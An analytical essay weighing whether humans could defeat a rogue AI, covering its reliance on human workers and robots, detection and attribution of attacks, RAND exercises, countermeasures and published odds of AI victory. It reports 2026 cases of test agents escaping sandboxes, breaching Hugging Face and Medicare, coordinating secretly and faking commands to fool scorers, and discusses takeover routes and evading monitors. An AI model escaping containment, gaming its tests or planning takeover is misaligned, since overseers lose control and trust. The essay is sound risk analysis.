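Any estimate of how many people the AI would need is a guess. Cotra, who now works at METR, debated the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). She guessed that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she said, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers might be enough. Lee doubted that it would fall so far. Even if robots did 99% of the work, he argued, people would still be needed in particular places to do the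 rest, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole replacing a cable. But he agreed that an AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

Tens of millions of forced labourers would be a serious weakness in an open conflict. The AI would have to feed and guard them, and they could work slowly, run away or break things. Volunteers would be more useful, and Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit some with promises of better treatment after the war. But even an AI with a whole country on its side might lack the chip factories or the engineers to run them.

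The AI could also stockpile parts. Suppose its human helpers can replace broken GPUs but nobody can make new ones. If interruptions came as often as they did in Llama 3's training, and each one destroyed a GPU, the AI would use up spares equal to about 18% of its fleet each year. A stockpile half the size of the fleet would then last nearly three years. The AI would also need spare electrical transformers and pumps.

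Better software could let the AI side do more with the same hardware. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AIs might first distil themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Even in the worst row of the table, a fourfold gain in efficiency would make up for the first year's losses. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but that partly reflects human research and cheaper chips, which an AI in hiding might not have. Software gains would also run out eventually, and they would not increase the power supply.

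### How quickly robots could take over the work

If robots could do all the physical work, the AI would no longer need people. Cotra calls AIs self-sufficient if they could maintain themselves and keep making more copies indefinitely even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

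Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what is holding robots back. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, though most are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, and that they will cost too much to repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week cannot replace a person who works for decades. Lee had once expected small delivery robots to be everywhere soon because they worked well and were useful, but six years later they were still uncommon.

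Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, is more optimistic about the hardware. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), he points out that people with simple two-fingered hook prostheses can farm and weld, so a capable AI should manage with imperfect hands. He then estimates how fast production could grow if AI could do all human mental work and control machines to do the physical work. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. An economy that could build its own workers could put nearly all its output into growth. Binder finds that this output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

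In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the maximum growth rates range from 0.53 to 0.79 a year, depending on the assumptions. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about 10 to 16 months. In the fastest case, all equipment runs around the clock, as it might in a war. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks for further gains, such as from leaving out buildings and services that exist only for human workers.

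*The Industrial Explosion*, published earlier by the research organisation Forethought, predicts that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. A reader objected that factories running on solar panels could not copy themselves as quickly as claimed. A similar objection to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* was that four hours of batteries would be far too little to make solar power reliable. An AI cut off from the grid would have the same problem from the first night.

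These growth rates are upper limits for a whole economy, and they assume that the robots already work as hoped. The tables don't show how long parts such as a robot's elbow will last. Binder also expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second, though he thinks robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years if investors invest heavily. If makers built 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled production every year after that, the total would not pass 30 million until the twelfth year, even if none broke.

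A rogue AI could not expect to match Binder's rates during a war, because it would hold only some of the industries it needed and people would be attacking them. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But an AI at war with humanity would still depend on people for those tasks.

### Which side gains from delay

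Before open conflict, delay probably helps a hidden AI. Companies would be building chips, power stations and robots at their own expense, and many of those machines might run on its software. People could also use the time to prepare, but only if they took the danger seriously. Once fighting begins, delay helps humans as long as the AI depends on suppliers it can no longer reach. It uses up its spare parts while most of the world's factories keep working for humans.

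This reverses if the AI can build and repair everything it needs. For example, if the AI starts with a hundredth of the world's industrial capacity and doubles it every year while human industry grows at an ordinary 3%, the AI catches up in about seven years. It never catches up if humans can run automated factories that double just as fast. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production.

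Humans who discovered a rogue AI before it was self-sufficient could therefore endure a long war more easily than humans who discovered it later. But they might not know which situation they were in. Planned Obsolescence predicts an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

Commercial competition could also move humanity through this period without anyone intending it. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to hold back. Each country would want automated factories because its rivals were building them, and together they might create the independent supply chain that a rogue AI would need.

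### Whether the AIs would fight as one side

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Many people object that if lots of companies and governments have AIs, a balance of power will stop any one AI from bringing down civilisation. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. That follows from his assumption, but he gives little evidence that the AIs would coordinate, and his conclusion may depend on this more than on the number of copies.

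Copies of one model could probably cooperate most easily. Models from different companies might have different goals, though similar training could still give them more in common with each other than with people. An AI with its own goals would also have to consider that a stronger AI might have no use for it after the war.

The distribution of hardware gives humans some reason for hope. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that much of the world's AI hardware lies outside the top developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the total in 2025. If a rogue AI controlled a fifth of the hardware behind Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 and AIs working for humans had the rest, the rogue side could run 7 to 34 million agents, against 26 to 137 million on the human side. But the leading developers may hold a much larger share within a few years, and having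 more agents would help humans little if the rogue agents were far more capable.

AIs on the human side would also have access to most of the world's chip factories and power stations, so they could replace their losses. They could help design weapons, find intrusions and run automated industry, and people would need that help to keep up with an AI whose production was doubling every year.

People would have to trust their own AIs while fighting another one. If commanders allowed these AIs to follow only simple orders, they might be too slow to help. Giving them control of the armed forces could make them more dangerous than the first rogue AI if they also went rogue. Karnofsky also worries that AIs which appeared to be helping might secretly side with the enemy, leaving humans with little use of their own servers and robots. A government that shut down every AI in response would lose its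 loyal ones too, and its people would have to face any remaining rogue copies without AI help.

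## What humans could do to stop it, and what each measure would cost

Shutting down every AI would be one of the bluntest ways to fight a rogue one. To choose a better response, people would have to notice the attack, work out who was behind it and agree on what to do. The AI could use any delay to spread or prepare.

### Noticing an attack

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it can take people to notice a problem. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200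 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in a shared software store in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around then, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. Engineers found that agents had taken control of it and shut it down, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day.

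Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alarm that led to this discovery. Without that alarm, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the evidence.

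Better detection and a faster response to what people had already seen would both have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's commercial products include an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do, but the tests ran without it. When OpenAI later tried the reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

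The other incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent searching for answers during a test gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI said the agent had not seen any personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

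By October, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet contact. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

| Target and start of the breach | Time until OpenAI knew its agents were involved | Time until OpenAI told the target |
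|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 18 June | 6 to 11 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 days | 9 days |
| New South Wales government, about the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |

Three breaches at one company can't establish a trend, and these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They tampered with their own records only to fool the program they thought would score their test. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked commands. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents could easily have concealed more if they had worried about human investigators, and that the next group might not give such a clear warning.

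Cotra expects that within six months, AI agents will probably be able to run a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models, while people kept supplying them with computers. One reader objected that most of the usual routes to a takeover, such as a robot coup, would not exist that soon. Another reader understood the six-month forecast to cover only the hidden operation, and thought a takeover might follow much later, once governments and armies depended on the company's AIs.

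Human investigators also struggle to keep up with the volume of evidence. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

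These breaches involved no violence, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted an employee there who said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended. OpenAI then shut down the models, but took until 29 July to find and stop the last copy. In an open conflict, the AI would have a goal that outlasted any test and would try to keep running on computers its developer did not control.

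### Finding out who is responsible

Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July attack because each had half of the evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. If an AI had escaped from its developer months earlier, or if the developer wanted to hide its responsibility, the victim might have nobody to compare evidence with.

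RAND, an American research organisation, has explored how officials might act under that uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

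They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

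Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied by group. Nine of the twelve people in the third group were junior analysts, and the last group consisted entirely of current and former officials. Everyone played an American official, so we can't infer from the exercise how the Chinese government would have reacted.

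The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks around the world | Essential partner |

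The participants thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A response designed for a hostile state could therefore help a rogue AI. Military threats can deter a government but may do little to deter an AI with no cities of its own. If the United States sent ships towards Taiwan, China might refuse to share what it knew about copies of the AI on Chinese networks. Mistaking a Chinese attack for a rogue AI's would also be dangerous, because the United States might show its defensive plans to the country that had attacked it.

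How sure officials need to be that China was responsible before they mobilise depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose that mobilising against an innocent China would do ten times as much harm as failing to mobilise against a guilty one. If p is the probability that China was responsible, the expected harm is 10(1 − p) from mobilising and p from holding back. These are equal when p is 10/11, so mobilising makes sense only if officials are more than about 91% sure. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the July attack suggests that evidence strong enough to pass a high threshold could take days to collect.

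The participants identified steps that officials could take before they knew who was responsible, because the steps would be useful in any case. Officials could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even these steps could hurt people. Disconnecting a water system protects it from a remote attack, for example, but could interrupt the supply if the operators do not have enough staff to run it by hand.

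### Agreeing on what to do

In the two runs that discussed public messaging, participants knew the attacker was an AI but still disagreed about whether to involve civilians. Some wanted civilians to help, as in wartime civil defence, possibly by destroying machines the AI could use. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Participants did not reach a consensus in either run.

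All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a large coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own most of the equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. Some participants suggested physical off switches, because an attacker might interfere with software switches. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. The participants also asked for estimates of the social and economic damage from emergency measures, which they would have needed to compare a shutdown with the attack.

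People would also need a way to talk to each other. One group noted that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All four groups wanted a back channel to China already in place for use against a rogue AI, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. The AI never communicated, which made its goals hard to judge, so the groups also asked for a better understanding of how such an AI might think.

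Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. The exercise's designers chose how far the agents would spread, so this is weak evidence of how far a real AI would get. The requests for basic plans and equipment are more informative, because many of these people had worked on national security and they did not think the United States had a plan ready.

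### Electromagnetic pulse

The groups' ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, who helped to write the report on the exercise, examined the more extreme measures in a separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself. It assumes an AI that is spreading around the globe, poses a catastrophic threat and can survive without human maintainers. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would be easier to defeat.

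Humans could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to destroy the computers and other equipment the AI depends on. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The first part of the pulse does this by creating sudden high voltages in wires and other conductors. At its standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would produce 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

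Many computers might survive. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, in some cases about tenfold, and the large data centres that would be the main targets may be well shielded. Vermeer doubts that anyone could know the real effect without setting off a weapon. The pulse is also strong over a much smaller area than people might expect. He assumes that one explosion covers about 100,000 square kilometres with a sufficiently strong field. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

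15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Attacking a known list of data centres would require fewer weapons, but in that case cutting off their electricity would do much less damage.

The harm to people could be enormous. A slower part of the pulse can wreck the equipment that carries electricity across a country, and the attack could also disable telephones and computers. Hospitals, water pumps and fuel stations would lose power over whole regions, so many of the deaths would probably be indirect. Vermeer does not estimate how many people would die. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a US first strike against them and retaliate.

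Even an electromagnetic pulse attack that worked as intended could leave humans worse off. It would damage the AI's computers, but also the factories and power stations that give humans their early advantage. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover sooner than humans. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option at all, and that it could make sense only against a threat to the survival of humanity or the US government.

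### Shutting down the internet

Humans could shut down the internet to try to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. This would not destroy any copies, so people would still have to find and remove each one. They would have to organise the search without the internet.

No single switch can turn off the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down, each aimed at a different part of the network. The first is to stop the largest network companies from telling other networks where to send data. This could make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but the United States would have to control nearly all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the country. Automatic systems might also detect the sudden change and reverse it.

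The second is to switch off the central servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be more practical. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers, so losing it could be much worse for humans than for a capable AI.

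The third measure is to disconnect the undersea cables and the exchange points, which are the buildings where networks meet. There are over 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points. A small number of exchange points carry a large share of the traffic, so disabling them would greatly slow communication between continents. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Satellites and private connections would still carry some data.

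An internet shutdown would do less physical damage than an electromagnetic pulse, and people could reverse parts of it. But banks, traffic control, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies all depend on the internet to some extent. The harm would grow the longer the shutdown lasted, so the AI might have an incentive to wait. If governments had to restore the network after a few days because shops were running out of food, they might have gained only that much time.

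Governments could cut connections far more freely if they prepared first, for example by ensuring that hospitals can work offline for a month instead of failing within hours. Vermeer expects a shutdown without such preparations to cause massive economic harm, but he does not estimate how much they would help.

### Using AI against AI

People could also use other AIs against the rogue one. Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI, both limited in what they can do by themselves. The first is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The second is a "hunter/killer AI" that would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

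Digital vermin would need to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them, and nobody knows whether they could. They would also use processing power on computers that people need, so a hospital's systems might slow down or fail even if the rogue AI had never entered them. Without an off switch, the vermin could remain after people had won the war. But the rogue AI might find a way to use the switch, so Vermeer treats it as desirable rather than essential.

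A hunter/killer AI could be more precise. It would also have a big advantage in computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on many stolen machines. Like any AI on the human side, though, it could go rogue itself if given the freedom it needed to win, and Vermeer is unsure whether the same system could be both effective and safe. It would also have to search other people's computers, and mistakes could delete data or stop equipment that people relied on.

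Vermeer still thinks defensive AI is more likely to work than the other options, although it is highly speculative. He imagines using it first, then restricting the internet, and using electromagnetic pulse weapons only as a last resort, which is also the order from least to most destructive. An internet shutdown could prevent the defensive AI from reaching the copies it was meant to delete, so the two measures would need careful coordination.

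He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres and separating networks, because they lack global reach. It also leaves out deterring the AI or persuading it to stop. These omitted measures could matter a great deal against a moderately superhuman AI, especially one with most of its copies in a few large buildings. The local measures also work better if governments have planned together, as Vermeer recommends, because they could then all act at once, each on its own territory.

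### Whether defences could keep pace

The measures so far all begin after the attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that people could also make the attack much less likely to succeed. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has one ending in which AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become immensely capable while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If AI transforms biology and engineering, he argued, it should transform medicine and security too.

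His example for disease combines several defences. He suggested that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a boost to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. With all three defences in place, that number would fall to one or less and the outbreak would stop growing.

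The multiplication assumes that the defences work independently and that nearly everyone has them. Suppose clean air reaches only the places where half of the infections occur. Airborne transmission would then fall to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of its original level, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6. The total reduction would be 1.6 × 3 × 1.5 = 7.2, and each person with measles could still infect up to 2.5 others. An engineered disease might also be worse than measles. Buterin's figures show that strong defences are possible in principle, but someone would have to install them in most of the world's buildings.

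On hacking, he argued that defenders may eventually have the advantage, because software developers can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own programs before anyone else sees the code. Events in 2026 partly support this. AI has already drafted repairs for Linux on a large scale, and after the July attack, OpenAI used its models to search its own infrastructure for flaws. But the agents had also discovered previously unknown flaws, and at one point they used one that was already public. Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them, and many organisations are slow to fix them.

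Buterin proposes giving people their own AI assistants as a defence against persuasion. An assistant that worked only for its user could warn of manipulation or check a claim before the user acted on it. But if millions of people used assistants built on the same compromised model, the attacker could reach all of them through a source they trusted.

By the time of the biological attack in AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, people have handed much of their economies and armed forces to AIs, and the leading American and Chinese systems are working together against humanity. The AIs would therefore control many of the factories that made the air filters, the laboratories that designed the tests, and the soldiers or robots that might fight back. Stopping the disease would not return these to human control. Better defences would help only if people built them before handing over so much,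 and kept control of them.

Buterin's argument looks stronger for a moderately superhuman AI than for the far more capable one in Kokotajlo's scenario. The weaker AI would have a smaller lead, so it would have fewer ways to surprise its opponents, and other people's AIs might be nearly as good. But a conflict with it could come sooner, while most buildings still had ordinary ventilation and most companies still ran old software.

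*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. It points out that effective safeguards would stop a rogue AI and would also stop a dictator, criminal or AI company from using an obedient one to seize power. Training an AI to follow its owner's intentions doesn't protect against an owner with bad ones. If people could reliably stop the harm itself, even powerful models that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's survival.

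That is a very high standard, and nobody has shown that it can be met against a superintelligence. Partial protection would still be valuable in a closer contest. If backup communications gave a government one more week to identify the attacker, it might avoid a war with the wrong country. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategies. Many such measures would also have ordinary uses. Cleaner air reduces the spread of flu, and manual controls keep water running when software fails for other reasons.

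Hardening would cost money and cause some inconvenience, while an electromagnetic pulse or a long internet shutdown could kill people. But governments would have to pay for hardening years in advance, without knowing whether an attack would ever come. If they waited for proof of a rogue AI, it would be too late to refit most buildings or rebuild most software, and only the most harmful measures would still be available.

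## Published estimates of who would win

Many people have said whether they think humans could defeat a hostile AI, but few have put a number on it, and most of those numbers are estimates of something else. The chance that AI kills everyone, for example, depends on whether anyone builds a dangerous AI and whether it attacks, as well as on who would win. Other writers have in mind an AI well above the moderately superhuman range.

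### Verdicts without numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most confident that the AI would win. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humans would have no chance against a superintelligence, which they describe as smarter than all of humanity put together. Their chapter on the fight is titled *We’d Lose*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes their comparison of such a war to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Besides being faster and able to copy itself, the AI could use science that humans have not yet discovered.

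Kraus does not report a probability for this step, but he mentions that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure also depends on someone building a superintelligence and on it being hostile. Several events together can't be more likely than any one of them, so Yudkowsky presumably thought an AI victory was at least that likely.

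In the book's main story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), runs a secret copy of itself and starts a pandemic, all before it becomes a true superintelligence. This makes the story more relevant to moderately superhuman AI than the chapter title suggests. But Sable takes over covertly, and nobody suspects an AI even though the plague lasts for years. The story is therefore little evidence of what would happen if governments knew they were at war.

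Kraus thinks the book leaves the AI's victory unproven, because every obstacle Sable gets past is a place where people could have stopped it. For example, developers could make it harder for an AI to steal its own weights, and cheap language models could check everything it writes for signs of a plot. Kraus also thinks that inventing the book's microscopic self-replicating factories might be difficult, "especially for only moderately superhuman AI systems". Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to save time by running simulations and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could greatly speed up research, but doesn't agree that it would remove the difficulty.

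He adds that billions of capable AI agents might exist by then, and that some might help humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep any of them loyal, so the agents might work together and exclude humans. Karnofsky's argument about outnumbered humans also depends on whether any of the agents would help humans, which is unsettled.

The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. Kraus thought it implausible that intelligence agencies would keep blaming human hackers for Sable's attacks, but OpenAI was slow to trace this attack to its own agents. However, OpenAI had run the tests without the kind of automatic monitoring Kraus recommends, which might have helped.

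Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, was also pessimistic when BBC Science Focus interviewed him around the release of the 2023 film *The Creator*. On the prospect of an AI declaring war, he laughed and asked, "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" He meant machines smarter than people, but did not say how much smarter. He added that the best grandmasters can't compete with chess programs, which is true in an even game but not when the human starts far enough ahead.

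Humans' dominance over chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it seems that a more intelligent AI would defeat humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People can also shape the AIs they build and decide how much power to give them, which chimpanzees could not do with humans.

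*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) concerns AI much closer to the moderately superhuman range. Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. One premise of the usual argument for AI catastrophe, as she sets it out, is that a realistic number of these systems could take control from humans if they had bad goals. In this argument, they might do it quickly, perhaps because minds only slightly better than ours could think of very destructive ideas. They might also do it slowly, by gaining more resources than people.

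Grace does not give a probability for this, and much of her essay questions whether such systems would seek control at all. An AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable might plan and negotiate well without considering a takeover. If she is right, fewer AIs would start a war, but we still would not know how well those that did would fare.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, came closest to estimating the odds. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

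| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AIs that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making versions that look useful but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
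| This grows until AIs have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible future | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

Carlsmith's fifth step concerns who would win. He gives AIs seeking power a 40% chance of permanently disempowering nearly everyone if they have already done over a trillion dollars of damage. He thought the situation would look dire by then, but that the world might still respond effectively. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and about a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. A long series of thefts and cyberattacks could do that much damage without anything resembling a war.

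Carlsmith's AIs do not have to be better than people at everything. He warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable", and adds that an AI could outperform the best individual workers but not the best human organisations, especially if those organisations had trustworthy AIs of their own. His 40% estimate therefore covers both moderately superhuman AIs and much stronger ones.

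The other 60% includes futures in which the AIs never go beyond the early damage, or in which the struggle is still undecided in 2070, so it is not humanity's chance of winning a war. The estimate also isn't limited to war, because AIs could disempower people mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

Carlsmith's 40% figure is compatible with very different odds of AIs winning a war. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the cases with a trillion dollars of damage turn into open war. If AIs disempower humanity in 20% of the cases without a war, they must win 60% of the wars to bring the total to 40%. If they disempower humanity in 60% of the cases without a war, they win only 20% of the wars.

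He also says his numbers are unstable. His overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each step. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note on the change has no new figures for the individual steps. If only the fifth step had changed, it would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%. He may well have changed several steps, so we can't treat 40% as his settled view.

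### Reference classes

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* instead uses historical frequencies from a *reference class*, a set of past events that resemble the one a forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster starts with how often the outcome happened in that set, then adjusts for what is different this time. Psychologists have found that people who start this way tend to make more realistic forecasts than people who reason only from the details of the case.

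Superhuman AI has no close precedent, so Freitas-Groff combined several loose ones, including the effect of humans on other species, known threats such as asteroids, past inventions, the power of governments and companies, and the record of existing AI systems. He used them to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it ends up controlling. Some of his averages for a fifty-year period are below.

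| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% of other species | 6% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (the chance that a major invention transforms society) |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% (a forecast share of the economy) |

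The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined and interpreted. Estimates of AI's share of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%.

The 5–60% range is the share of resources the AI would control, not its chance of victory. If AIs peacefully ran a quarter of the world's companies, they might control about 25% of its resources without a war. An AI with a one in four chance of seizing everything would also control 25% on average. The table itself mixes shares with probabilities, because Freitas-Groff uses the chance that an invention transforms society in place of a share, which he admits is quite different.

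The species figures vary widely with the choice of class. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so a class of humans alone would suggest a 50% chance of extinction. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, other intelligent animals have not caused extinctions. He therefore also divides the 50% by the number of great ape species (eight), which gives 6.25%, and by the approximate number of primate species (450), which gives 0.11%. He includes all of these figures in his average and gives the species class more weight than any other.

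The estimate from inventions depends heavily on a mathematical assumption. If people have made n threatening inventions and k of them have caused human extinction, the method he uses puts the chance for the next one at

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

k must be zero, because nobody would be alive to do the calculation if one of the inventions had caused human extinction. With seven threatening inventions, the answer is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. Another standard starting assumption changes the formula to (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/9, or about 11%. The result also depends on which inventions people count as threatening.

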